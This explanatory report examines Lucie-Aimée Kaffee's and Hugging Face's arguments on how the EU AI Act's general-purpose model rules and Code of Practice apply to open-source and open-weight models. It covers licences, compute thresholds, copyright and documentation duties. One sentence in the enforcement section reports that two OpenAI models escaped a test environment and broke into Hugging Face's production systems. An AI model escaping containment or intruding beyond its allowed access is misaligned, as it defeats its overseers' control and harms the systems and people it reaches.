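# Lucie-Aimée Kaffee on open-source and open-weight models under the EU AI Act

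## Who is Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, and which rules are at issue?

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee is a computer scientist who leads European policy work at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public platform for sharing AI models. Since late 2024, Kaffee and a few colleagues have published a series of arguments about the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. They focus on how rules for large, versatile models should apply when the developer lets anyone download the model for free.

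Kaffee's full title is EU Policy Lead and Applied Researcher. OpenForum Europe's 2025 conference biography, *Dr. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, mentions a PhD in computer science and work on AI for online communities such as Wikipedia. The WeAreDevelopers speaker profile, *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, still listed the same title in August 2026, and there is no sign of a change since. Kaffee also continues to do research alongside the policy work. In early 2025, Kaffee used a personal Hugging Face page to announce a paper, written with three co-authors, on what five language models assume about people from their names.

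### What Hugging Face has at stake

In 2023 Hugging Face hosted about 250,000 models. By September 2026 the figure was more than 3 million, with 18 million users, according to NVIDIA, the American chipmaker that has agreed to buy the company. Hugging Face is a US company, but its founders are French and half its staff work in Paris, as Ossowski notes in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*

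Hugging Face gains fairly directly from light rules on open models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer and mostly not on the site that hosts the model. But a developer who finds the duties too burdensome or too risky may decide not to upload a model, or may shut out European users, leaving the platform with less to offer. Some duties, such as documentation, probably help the company, though, by bringing developers to its platform. In the *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite recommend Hugging Face's own model cards (standard description pages), watermarking and opt-out tools as ways to prepare for compliance.

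Hugging Face also has legal worries as a host. In July 2026 the European Commission was examining a research report alleging that the platform gives access to tools for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

NVIDIA announced the $12.93 billion purchase on 3 September 2026. Estrada (2026) put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concluded that NVIDIA was paying more for the company's position in open-source AI than for its current business. NVIDIA promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need NVIDIA chips to use it.

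The deal has not closed. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether it would give NVIDIA control over a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

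If the acquisition closes, Hugging Face's owner will also have an interest in the Act as a model developer. NVIDIA has released more than 500 models on the platform, and its Nemotron-4 340B was among the eight models that Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite listed in 2024 as large enough for the Act's strictest tier. The documents discussed here all predate the agreement, although NVIDIA was already an investor in Hugging Face before it.

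### Weights, openness and training compute

Developers first choose a model's architecture, which fixes how many adjustable numbers, called parameters, the model has and how they connect. Training on data then gives each parameter a value, and those values are the model's weights. The developer can't take back copies of the weights once others have them, and anyone with a copy and some code to run it can use the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a particular job, at a fraction of the original cost.

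An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, regardless of what the licence permits or how little the developer discloses about training. For example, the weights of Meta's Llama models are available, but Meta's licence sets conditions on their use. "Open source" has a narrower meaning in the Act. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage.

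Source code is usually enough to explain and reproduce what ordinary software does, but a trained model's behaviour also depends on its training data and training procedure, which the weights don't reveal. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act even if outsiders can't rebuild it.

The Act's special rules for models cover only general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products. A large language model is the typical example. A chatbot built on one is an AI system, which falls under separate rules. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market, and a provider outside the EU is covered if it offers the model there.

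The Act measures a model's scale by the computation that went into training it, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers rarely need to log every operation, because a simple estimate comes close:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. Running the token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. So a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs around 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out near 3.8 × 10^25. (In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active ones count.)

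### The two tiers and the timetable

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties: to produce technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two under certain conditions. The Act adds further duties for models with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models, including open-source ones, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

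These rules arrived in stages:

- 2021: The Commission proposes the Act. Its draft regulates AI systems and leaves models on their own alone.
- 2023: Parliament settles its position in the spring and adds duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models. Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission then negotiate, and reach a deal in December.
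- 1 August 2024: The Act enters into force.
- 14 November 2024: Independent experts publish the first draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the later drafts to 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.
- 22 April 2025: The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opens a consultation on guidelines about who and what the rules cover.
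- July 2025: The final Code and the Commission's guidelines appear.
- 2 August 2025: The duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, to simplify the Act.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains powers to enforce the general-purpose rules.

The omnibus seems to have changed little for open models. Its main effect for businesses is to postpone the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, according to an analysis from Fudan University. From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. That ban could matter to Hugging Face as a host. But both changes concern systems, and there is no sign that the omnibus altered the open-source exemption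 or the duties on general-purpose models.

It also did not delay enforcement of those duties. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, and providers who don't comply face fines of up to 3% of global turnover. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit doing this had 36 staff. These powers took effect days after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

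### What Hugging Face asked for in 2023

Hugging Face's main attempt to shape the law itself came in July 2023, before Kaffee's published work on the Act. With GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future, it issued *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper aimed at the final negotiation. No individuals signed the paper, and Hugging Face presented it as the company's position in *AI Policy @🤗*, so its contents should not be credited to Kaffee.

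The coalition mainly objected to Parliament's Article 28b, on foundation models. Parliament had exempted open-source components from much of the Act but excluded foundation models from that exemption. The coalition thought several of the resulting duties were unworkable for volunteers. A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. Logging energy use falls to the owner of the computing cluster, and open projects usually borrow theirs. Keeping documentation for ten years requires someone to remain responsible for it that long, but EleutherAI, which had released over two dozen language models, was an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

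These are good objections to the particular duties, but a weaker argument for treating openness itself as special, since a small company with a closed model would struggle with some of the same duties. The coalition partly recognised this and proposed sorting models by commercial deployment and scale as well as openness.

Its paper made five requests, and the final Act met them unevenly.

The coalition's biggest request was for two tiers of duties on foundation models, with a baseline for all and heavier requirements only for models in commercial use or above some threshold. The Act adopted that structure. The coalition was willing to accept technical documentation, data governance and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, including open ones, but the Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation duty and requires risk assessment only for the upper tier. The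 coalition also wanted the AI Office to set the threshold on the basis of research, but legislators wrote a number into the law, which the Commission can amend.

The coalition also wanted the Act to say that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories does not subject developers to its requirements. It got perhaps half of what it wanted. The Act spares suppliers of open-source tools and components from some duties towards the companies that build on them, but this does not apply to general-purpose models, and offering one for download can count as placing it on the market. The exemption for open-source AI systems also has large gaps. It does not cover prohibited or high-risk uses, and the law firm Orrick calls it "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act: Application to Open-Source Projects* (2024).

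The coalition mostly lost on research. It asked for room to test systems in real-world conditions, because public demos let many more people find a model's faults. The Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research. But it kept, almost unchanged, the sentence the coalition had objected to, which excludes real-world testing from the exemption for research and development.

The coalition's two remaining requests were smaller. It asked for a clear definition of "AI component". The Act describes the term in its preamble but does not include it among its formal definitions. The coalition also asked for a strong AI Office that would work with open-source developers. The office exists within the Commission, alongside an advisory forum for outside groups, but the Act reserves no forum seats for open-source developers.

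It is hard to say how much of this the coalition caused, because other groups were also lobbying and Parliament's draft already contained some of what the coalition wanted.

### The documents Kaffee signed

Kaffee's published work on the Act begins after it entered into force, when the open questions were about how to apply it. The earliest item is Hugging Face's November 2024 response to the first draft of the Code. Yacine Jernite names Kaffee and Bruna Trevelin as partners on it in the Hugging Face post *Policy Thoughts in the EU AI Act Implementation*. The guide for developers followed on 2 December. Ten days later, Jernite and Kaffee published *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), which draws on the November response. The last signed piece is *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025).

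| Date | Document | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Response to the first draft of the Code | Jernite, Kaffee, Trevelin |
| 2 December 2024 | Guide to the Act for open-source developers | Trevelin, Kaffee, Jernite |
| 12 December 2024 | Article on systemic risks in the first draft | Jernite, Kaffee |
| 13 March 2025 | Comments on the third draft | Kaffee and one co-author |

The December guide mostly explains the law, and the two articles on the Code argue for changes. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* builds on the December guide. A second guide, published in August 2025, covers only the general-purpose rules. MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025) credits it to Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, so its claims should be attributed to those organisations.

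Hugging Face's public list of policy submissions contains three more responses: to an AI Office consultation in September 2024, to the second draft of the Code in January 2025, and to the consultation on the guidelines in May 2025. The list doesn't name their authors. Kaffee updated the list of EU responses in June 2025, which shows she was involved in the policy work but not whether she wrote any of these responses.

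## Which open models are exempt, and from what?

The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and, for providers based outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative inside it. All the other duties remain, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Open source, no systemic risk | Not open source, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open source or not |
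|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities (Article 53) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-data summary (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere (Article 54) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

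Kaffee co-wrote two guides to who qualifies for the exemption. The December 2024 guide, by Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite, covers it in a few paragraphs, mostly advising developers to check their licence. The August 2025 guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, by Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee, Trevelin, Toussignant and Jernite, goes through the conditions one by one. Press coverage credited it to three organisations, but its six authors present the views as their own and not necessarily their employers'.

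The later guide could be more precise because the European Commission had just published its interpretation of the Act, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Size and commercial activity

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, without a numerical threshold. The Commission added one. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

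To justify the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with around a billion parameters and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model exceeds the threshold. A model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens is above it, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens is below it.

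The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold could still qualify. Osborne and colleagues explain this correctly, except that their summary refers to "cumulative" compute, which the Commission uses only for the systemic-risk threshold. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so a developer can leave out compute used to generate synthetic training data.

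The next condition is that somebody has placed the model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free. The 2024 guide doesn't discuss this. Osborne and colleagues think hobbyists probably don't meet this condition. The Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities should not normally count as business. The preamble to another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, also treats open-source software as non-commercial if its maker doesn't monetise it, though they concede that this law probably isn't binding here.

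The guidelines list a first upload to a public hub as an example of placing a model on the market, but they also defer to the Blue Guide and call for case-by-case assessment.

Few hobbyists will need an answer. One of the Commission's eight examples, an image model, took 200,000 hours on A100 chips to reach 10^23 FLOP, well beyond most spare-time budgets. The uncertainty matters more for volunteer groups with donated computing time, such as EleutherAI in its early years. The Commission would usually treat the coordinator of such a group as the provider.

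Developers can also avoid being a model's provider by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead, so a European start-up may have to meet a provider's duties for a model it didn't train.

### Research models

The Act exempts models developed and "put into service" for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Osborne and colleagues take this to mean that researchers, especially those in universities and non-profits, have no duties under the Act when they release a model as a scientific artefact.

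Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position*, first posted in June 2025, that releasing a model may end its exemption. Their argument rests on the phrase "put into service", which in the Act means supplying something to its first user or using it oneself. Offering a model to the public instead counts as placing it on the market, which the exemption doesn't mention. So a lab that trains a model for its own experiments is covered, but a lab that uploads the same model alongside a paper may not be, even if the download is free. The words "sole purpose" are another problem, since anyone can use a published model to develop products.

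This reading of the text is reasonable, but one step is weak. Wernick and Meding use a dictionary definition of research to suggest that uploading a model isn't part of it. One could equally say that letting others check the results is part of science, and they acknowledge that major conferences encourage authors to publish models and code. Researchers also have a second defence, because placing a model on the market requires commercial activity. A university that publishes a model outside any business context may therefore have no obligations even if the research exemption doesn't apply. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial activity" is itself unclear.

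The Commission also seems to lean towards the researchers, judging by a footnote in its guidelines. When it settled on 10^23 FLOP, it dropped several smaller models from its examples because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This is only a footnote, but it would be odd to include it if the Commission planned to pursue university labs.

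The reassurance therefore seems sound for most academic work but less reliable for company research labs. Osborne and colleagues also extend the exemption to development "primarily aimed" at releasing a scientific artefact, whereas the Act says "sole purpose". A corporate lab could meet their looser test without qualifying for the exemption under the Act.

Lawmakers have not resolved the question. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the July 2026 changes left the wording the same. According to the EU portal Interoperable Europe, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on how the research exemptions work.

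### Licence, documentation and money

To be exempt, a general-purpose model that is on the market and not purely for research needs a licence that lets everyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission accepts conditions such as crediting the developer or sharing derivatives on the same terms. It rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a separate commercial licence for some uses, or restrict use above a certain number of users.

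Llama fails on the last of these. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for a separate licence. The clause affects only a handful of companies, but it is enough to disqualify Meta from the exemption. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, passes because it comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model if they keep the notices. Osborne and colleagues use the two models as examples of failing and passing.

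Two months before the guidelines, De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, called the term "free and open-source" ambiguous. De Gregorio warned that most open-weight models would lose the exemption and face the full systemic-risk duties under a strict reading, which requires developers to release their training data, while a loose reading could let dangerous models escape scrutiny.

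If a model fails the licence test, its provider has only the ordinary duties unless the model also has systemic risk, which depends on capability and compute. Providers of models with systemic risk can't use the exemption, whatever the licence. To qualify for the exemption, providers must publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information, but not its data, so a strict reading that also requires the data doesn't fit the Act.

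De Gregorio is right that the term leaves room for dispute, though, and the guidelines haven't removed all of it. Under the guidelines, a licence should allow use without restrictions, other than those on attribution and sharing terms. But they also allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Many model licences list forbidden uses, and developers can't easily tell how long or broad such a list can get before they lose the exemption.

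To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish usage information as well as the weights. The Commission expects this information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. An exempt developer therefore still has to publish a good part of what downstream companies need. The main difference is that it does not have to keep a formal record of training, testing and evaluation.

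Finally, the developer must not monetise the model. This condition is missing from the exemption as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which mentions only the licence and the published information. It comes from the Act's preamble and the guidelines, so it is probably the condition most open to challenge in court. The 2024 guide leaves it out. The Commission counts these as monetisation:

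- free academic use combined with paid commercial use
- support or maintenance that users have to buy to get the model
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, behind a fee or advertisements
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless this serves only the model's security

Providers can offer optional paid services and premium versions as long as the model itself stays free and open. Putting a model in an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation.

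Hugging Face lets developers "gate" a model, so that users must agree to share their username and email address before downloading it. A developer who does this to build a mailing list could unexpectedly lose the exemption because of the rule on personal data.

### SmolLM3 and its fine-tunes

Hugging Face's own SmolLM3 shows how the conditions work together. It has about 3 billion parameters, and Hugging Face trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier:

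6 × 3 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

SmolLM3's estimated training compute is twice the indicative threshold. The Commission tolerates errors of 30% in these estimates, and even an error that large would leave the model above the threshold. SmolLM3 writes text and handles many tasks, so it is very likely a general-purpose model. Hugging Face is probably a provider because it is a company, which makes a commercial context likely. But the open-source exemption probably applies, since the licence is Apache 2.0, the weights and documentation are public, and nobody has to pay for access or buy Hugging Face's other services to use the model. Hugging Face would still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and Osborne and colleagues point readers to SmolLM3's summary as an example for their own.

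Almost nobody who adapts SmolLM3 will become a provider in turn. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for SmolLM3 is about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose a small company fine-tunes the whole model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens:

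6 × 3 billion × 100 million = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about 1/37,000 of the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the gap depends only on the amount of data, and the company would need to train on roughly 3.7 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. If it could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, which is still about 18,000 times more than it used. A company that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its own changes, such as providing a summary of the data it had added.

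This is much narrower than what developers read in 2024, when Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite wrote that modified and fine-tuned models also had to comply with the obligations, and gave no lower limit. The Act doesn't specify how large a modification must be. The Commission issued guidance on this only in July 2025, which explains the change between the guides.

The rule should reassure most fine-tuners, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now. But compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. De Gregorio points out that users can remove a model's safety training with far fewer resources than the original training took. Since the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle treat someone as a provider if their modification used little compute but changed the model drastically.

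### Openness without the data

A developer can meet every condition of the exemption without saying what the model was trained on. The training-data summary is a separate duty that also applies to developers of closed models. Kaffee's later research suggests that this gap in the conditions matters.

In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (December 2025), Kaffee and Longpre wrote that "transparency is collapsing" among open-weight models. They said that most downloaded models disclosed meaningful information about their training data in 2022, but that the share had fallen below 40% by 2025. They also criticised policymakers for treating open source as a stable and inherently accessible category.

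The figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study that Kaffee co-led with Shayne Longpre of MIT. Kaffee also led the collection of the download data from Hugging Face's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025. The team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

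To study training data, the team selected the 200 most downloaded models of each week. These 2,875 models made up about half of all downloads. Paid annotators then searched each model's page and papers for its training datasets.

| Share of downloads | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| No information on training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

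The trend is large and steady, but the article describes it loosely. The 39.8% covers only models whose main datasets are both named and public. Other models came with a general description of their data, or a list of datasets that outsiders can't get. Including those, as many as 57% of downloads in 2025 may have come with at least some information about the data. The percentages are also shares of downloads, so a few very popular models can change them a lot.

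The method probably exaggerates the most recent drop as well. Annotators judged an adapted model only on the data its maker had added, so they labelled a compressed copy of a fully documented model "not disclosed" if the uploader didn't mention any new data. Compressed ("quantised") models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, which could explain a good part of that year's change. In 2023 they were only about 1% of downloads, too few to explain that year's fall from 79% to 59%.

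Many of the models in the study also fall outside the Act's rules. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, and nearly a quarter of downloads went to models that classify text or turn it into numerical representations. The study is good evidence of the norms for open releases but weaker evidence of how providers of general-purpose models behave.

Even with these caveats, the exemption does little to encourage the openness that Kaffee and Longpre find lacking, which is public training data. OLMo 2 comes with its training data, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the most popular recent models in the study, has a permissive licence and public weights but no public training set. Both seem to qualify for the same exemption. A developer who publishes the data gains nothing more under it, and may make it easier for rightsholders to find their work and sue.

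The exemption does reward the freedom to use and adapt models, which Kaffee and the co-authors also value. It gives developers a reason to drop clauses like Meta's, and perhaps to add a proper licence to models that lack one, which accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025. But Osborne and colleagues go too far when they describe the waived duties as redundant or impractical for open models. The authorities can't tell from public weights how a developer trained and tested a model, which is much of what the waived documentation would cover.

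For training data, the Act relies instead on the summary that every provider must publish. The download figures can't show whether this works, because they end in August 2025, when the duty began, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

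## What do the remaining duties cost small developers and researchers?

Developers of a model that qualifies for the open-source exemption still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This work looks manageable for a small team that trains on existing public datasets. A team that crawls the web for its own data has more to do, and both teams may worry more about the legal risk than the paperwork.

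Kaffee's arguments about these duties come mainly from two Hugging Face articles on drafts of the Code of Practice. Jernite and Kaffee wrote about the first draft in December 2024, and Kaffee and one co-author wrote about the third in March 2025. They wanted less paperwork for open models and more public disclosure from everyone else. In March, Kaffee and the co-author thought enforceable commitments could do the most good in transparency and copyright, and complained that the drafters had "severely deprioritized" both.

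Lobbyists usually took a different position. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, for example, welcomed changes to the same transparency section and asked for further simplification.

The final Code of July 2025 gave Kaffee and the co-authors some of what they wanted:

| Request | Final Code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
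| Less documentation for open models | Most are exempt, as the Act already provided | Met |
| More documentation made public | Encouraged only | Refused |
| Energy, personal-data and test information for companies building on a model | The first two go to authorities; the general form has no entry for test results | Refused |
| Training-data information for the same companies | Types, broad sources and processing | Partly met |
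| A clear link between documentation and the training-data summary | Shared categories and less duplication | Met |
| Common guidance on copyright policies | Each developer writes a policy, but with common contents | Partly met |
| Common standards for copyright opt-outs | Kept and made stricter | Met |
| Rules that work for open datasets | No duty to check how others collected data, but copyright law still applies | Partly met |
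| Clear exemptions for SMEs | A general statement about size, narrower than in the third draft | Refused |
| Sharing of evaluations | Support for sharing methods; results go to the AI Office, with public summaries only where systemic risk requires them | Partly met |

None of the "met" entries can be credited to Hugging Face, because the drafters did not say which submissions led to which changes. They received 354 submissions on the first draft alone, according to the European AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

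### Documentation

Jernite and Kaffee thought the first draft's documentation duties were broadly right. But they noted that developers would give several kinds of information only to the AI Office, when outside researchers and companies building on the model could also use it. They recommended more public documentation and wording that better suited collaborative projects.

By March, Kaffee and the co-author thought things had got worse. Companies building on a model would no longer learn what was in its training data. Information about energy use, the handling of personal or prohibited data, and certain evaluations would go only to authorities.

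Their argument about training data is the strongest. A company that tests a model needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, because a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. A developer that documents its data also risks more legal scrutiny than a rival that doesn't, and requiring everyone to document theirs would remove that disadvantage.

The complaint about authorities is partly wrong about the history, because the second draft already reserved information on energy, personal-data measures and test results for them. The bigger change in the third draft was that developers had to record less. The second draft had covered the location of the hardware, the energy mix and the emissions from training. The form in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) covered only the amount of energy and how the developer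 measured it. Only providers of models with systemic risk had to give detailed evaluation results.

The argument for sharing energy figures is also weak. Kaffee and the co-author said these figures help companies judge where they can safely deploy a model, but companies can learn little about that from the electricity used in training. A small firm would benefit more from knowing the cost of running the model, which Jernite and Kaffee had mentioned in December.

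In the final *Model Documentation Form*, developers tell companies building on their model what types of data they trained it on, broadly where the data came from and how they processed it. Only authorities receive a fuller description of the data. The form has no entry for test results, although the Act requires technical documentation to include them. Its data categories come from the official template for the public training-data summary, and developers needn't explain their rights to third-party data again if they have already done so in the summary. Jernite and Kaffee had asked the drafters to clarify how the two documents fit together.

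The final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* exempts qualifying open models from the form entirely. Kaffee and the co-author welcomed this exemption as an addition in the third draft, but the second draft already contained it in the same words.

The form's recommended answer lengths add up to about 3,000 words, plus measurements such as training compute. A team with good records could perhaps write this in a few days. But developers must also keep old versions of the form for ten years, and they normally have 14 days to answer questions from companies building on the model. Those duties would be much harder for a volunteer group with thousands of users it has never met, so the exemption probably saves more work than filling in the form would take.

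### Copyright policies and opt-outs

EU copyright law lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. This is called text and data mining, and it can include training a model. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights, but they can't opt out of mining for scientific research. A provider's copyright policy must cover these opt-outs.

Jernite and Kaffee feared that separate policies would leave small developers without shared tools and make authors deal with a different procedure at every company. A large company could absorb the cost of writing a policy more easily than an open project or a dataset maker, whose work also has many more possible uses. Jernite and Kaffee recommended common guidance on what an acceptable policy looks like at each stage of development.

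In March, Kaffee and the co-author added that organisations releasing models for open-ended use in many jurisdictions find it especially hard to write a policy for complying with EU law. This argument is weaker because most of the policy covers how the developer collects training data, which happens before release and doesn't depend on what users later do. The difficulty mainly concerns infringing outputs, because the developer can't control how others run the model.

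The Act requires a copyright policy, so the Code's drafters could not have dropped it, but they did standardise its contents. Under the final copyright chapter, each signatory describes its policy in a single document that includes the same set of measures. Signatories must also check that their measures comply with each member state's version of EU copyright law before copying works there, which is harder for a small team without a lawyer.

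Kaffee and the co-author were happier with the third draft's plans for opt-outs. Developers would have to follow robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages crawlers should not visit. EU-level discussions would help settle which other signals count as opt-outs, and an EU website would list piracy sites to avoid. Small developers can follow rules like these without much legal help.

The final Code keeps these plans but makes the duties stricter. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) set a "best efforts" standard for respecting opt-out signals other than robots.txt. The final text drops that qualification for signals that a recognised standards body has adopted, or that are widely used and agreed at EU level. The law firm Freshfields concludes in its guide, *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, that the final copyright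 chapter "significantly raises the bar" compared with the third draft.

Jernite and Kaffee were also concerned about requirements that don't fit open datasets. Their article gave no details, but a likely example is the second draft's requirement, described by Wolters Kluwer, that developers seek assurances about copyright from third parties that supplied their data. With an open dataset, there may be nobody to give such an assurance. Under the third draft, developers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data's collectors had followed robots.txt, and the final Code has no such measure.

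A small team that signs the Code but uses only datasets that others collected independently can skip the crawling rules. It still needs a written policy, someone responsible for it, a contact point, a complaints procedure and safeguards against infringing outputs. Copyright law still applies to the data the team copies, so the Code reduces its administrative work but not its risk of being sued.

The clearest improvement for open developers is that they no longer have to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms. The second draft required this of all developers, even though open-source licences must not forbid particular uses. In the final version, open developers only have to warn users in the documentation.

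In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, says it raised this problem after the first draft and wrote to the drafters with other groups after the second. The third draft exempted open models from the prohibition. The timing is consistent with the organisation having influenced the change, but this is its own account. It also objected to compulsory acceptable-use policies, but the second draft had already exempted most open models from the documentation measure that included these policies.

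### Small companies

Kaffee and a co-author said that the second draft explicitly exempted SMEs from some copyright duties, while the third left it unclear when an exemption applied. The third draft included only a general statement that compliance should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacities, taking account of SMEs. A small firm could use this to argue for lighter duties, but would not know which ones it could skip.

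The final wording is narrower. It applies only to commitments "that require proportionate measures", and in the copyright chapter only the commitment on safeguards against infringing outputs uses the word "proportionate". If that wording is read literally, a five-person company has the same duties on copyright policies, crawlers and complaints as Google. But the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for SMEs to comply, without excessive cost, so a small firm could still ask for leniency.

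Wolters Kluwer, by contrast, warned that excluding SMEs "may be seen as a loophole", given how many AI start-ups there are. This is a fair concern, since a small firm can crawl as many websites as a large one. An exemption based on how much data a developer collects might suit copyright better than one based on headcount.

### Sharing evaluations

The Code's evaluation duties apply only to models with systemic risk, but smaller teams can benefit if large companies publish how they tested their models and what they found. A small team can then reuse a test instead of designing its own, and outside researchers can check the companies' claims.

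Jernite and Kaffee supported the first draft's measures on sharing tools and results. They said that the second draft encouraged larger companies to share evaluations, but that Measure II.4.10 of the third discouraged it. They called this "disappointing", especially since the same draft acknowledged elsewhere that sharing was important.

Some evaluation material is worth keeping private because developers can train on published test questions, which makes the test useless, and because detailed results on dangerous capabilities could help people misuse a model. These are reasons to withhold particular questions or details, not all results.

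In the preamble to the final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. But developers send their results to the AI Office in a report on each model. They publish a summary of that report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Small teams may therefore learn how to run a test without seeing how the leading models did on it.

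### Why open developers have these duties too

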